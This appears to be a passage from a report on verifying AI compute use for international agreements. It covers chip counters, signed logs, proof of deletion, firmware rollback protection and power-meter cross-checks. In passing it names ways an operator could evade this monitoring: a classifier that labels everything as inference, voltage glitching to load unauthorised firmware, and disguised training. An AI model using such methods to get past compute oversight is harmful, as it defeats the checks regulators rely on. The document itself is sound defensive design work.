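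Software that mishandles a counter reset can lose more of the record than the reset itself. Suppose a chip's total is 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at the start of a month and 0.4 × 10²¹ at the end because the counter restarted from zero in between. A program that subtracts the first total from the second and treats the negative result as zero will record no work for the month. With a restart count, the auditor knows to add the work done before the reset to the work done after it. If the total is saved hourly, at most an hour of work should be missing.

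Numbering the intervals makes gaps easier to detect and avoids some clock problems. In the scheme by Jawurek and colleagues, the meter numbers its intervals from a fixed starting point, and the supplier checks that each signed batch is the next in line. If a chip did the same, a change to summer time would not create a missing or repeated hour. The auditor could also limit how far a false clock could mislead it by sending a new random number each day for the chip to include in that day's entry. The chip can't have signed an entry containing that number before the number arrived. The auditor's receipt shows that the entry existed by the time the auditor issued the receipt.

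When an operator replaces a chip, the auditor needs to know that the new records come from a different device. Gloria Z explains that chips with a trusted execution environment, a protected area for sensitive software, have a unique secret key built in. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Without the certificate, a valid signature shows only that some key signed the record. The operator should keep a failed chip until an inspector has examined it, because otherwise the operator could explain any missing total by claiming that a chip broke.

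### Why deletion is hard to prove

An operator can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. The 60 days of continuous telemetry in the illustrative schedule take up 18.7 TB, so one person could carry all of it out of the building on a single 24 TB drive. Copies may also remain unintentionally in backups or on an engineer's laptop.

An auditor can show that a particular device no longer holds the data. Cankaya describes a test in which the auditor fills all of the device's storage with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen parts of it under a time limit. If the device returns the correct data quickly enough, it has no room left for the old records. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. The auditor has to make sure that the device isn't fetching the answers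 from another machine, and the test can't detect a copy on a disconnected drive stored elsewhere.

The operator can make every encrypted copy of a log unreadable, including copies it has lost track of, by encrypting each day's log with a different key and destroying the key when the retention period ends. This fails if someone has copied the key or saved a decrypted version of the log. Keeping the key inside protected hardware makes copying the key less likely but does nothing about decrypted versions.

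The need for proof of deletion depends on who holds the copies. An operator usually wants its old logs gone, so an auditor has little reason to demand proof. Customers whose activity appears in the logs have more reason to want it, and so does an operator that has given copies to an auditor. Cankaya's design avoids the need to give an auditor copies by keeping readable data inside the operator's facility. Commitments can make a secret copy more dangerous, because a thief who has both the readings and their random numbers can use the signed root to convince a buyer that the log is genuine.

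### What trustworthy counters need

None of these steps can correct a false reading, so the procedure depends on the three hardware safeguards that Rahman and Tajdari require: counters the operator can't tamper with, signed readings it can't replay, and verified monitoring software. The verification must cover the classifier and the code that prepares its input, or the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference. This matters especially once the operator deletes the detailed logs, because nobody can correct false labels after that. Verified software could also compute summaries that Pedersen commitments can't check, such as minimums and distributions, without revealing the readings. But verification shows only that a particular program started on the chip. Someone still has to review that program, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the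 biggest problem. A government may not accept a certificate from a manufacturer in a rival country.

Firmware updates are another possible route for tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which a chip rejects any firmware with a version number below a value in its secure memory, so an operator can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. However, an attacker with physical access may be able to make the chip accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its voltage as it checks the firmware's signature. For checking past use, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough if tampering with large numbers of chips leaves visible traces. Hardware that disables itself under attack is necessary only for guarantees about future use.

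*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the counters against power meters on the supply to each server, which inspectors would read on site under the operator's supervision. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and backup generators. Keeping each server's daily energy total with the chips' own totals would add very little data and could expose some disguised training that the chips' counters miss. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug tests, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more at the wall than the AI chip reported during ordinary AI and scientific work. For four families of disguised training, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the computer's ordinary processor busy.
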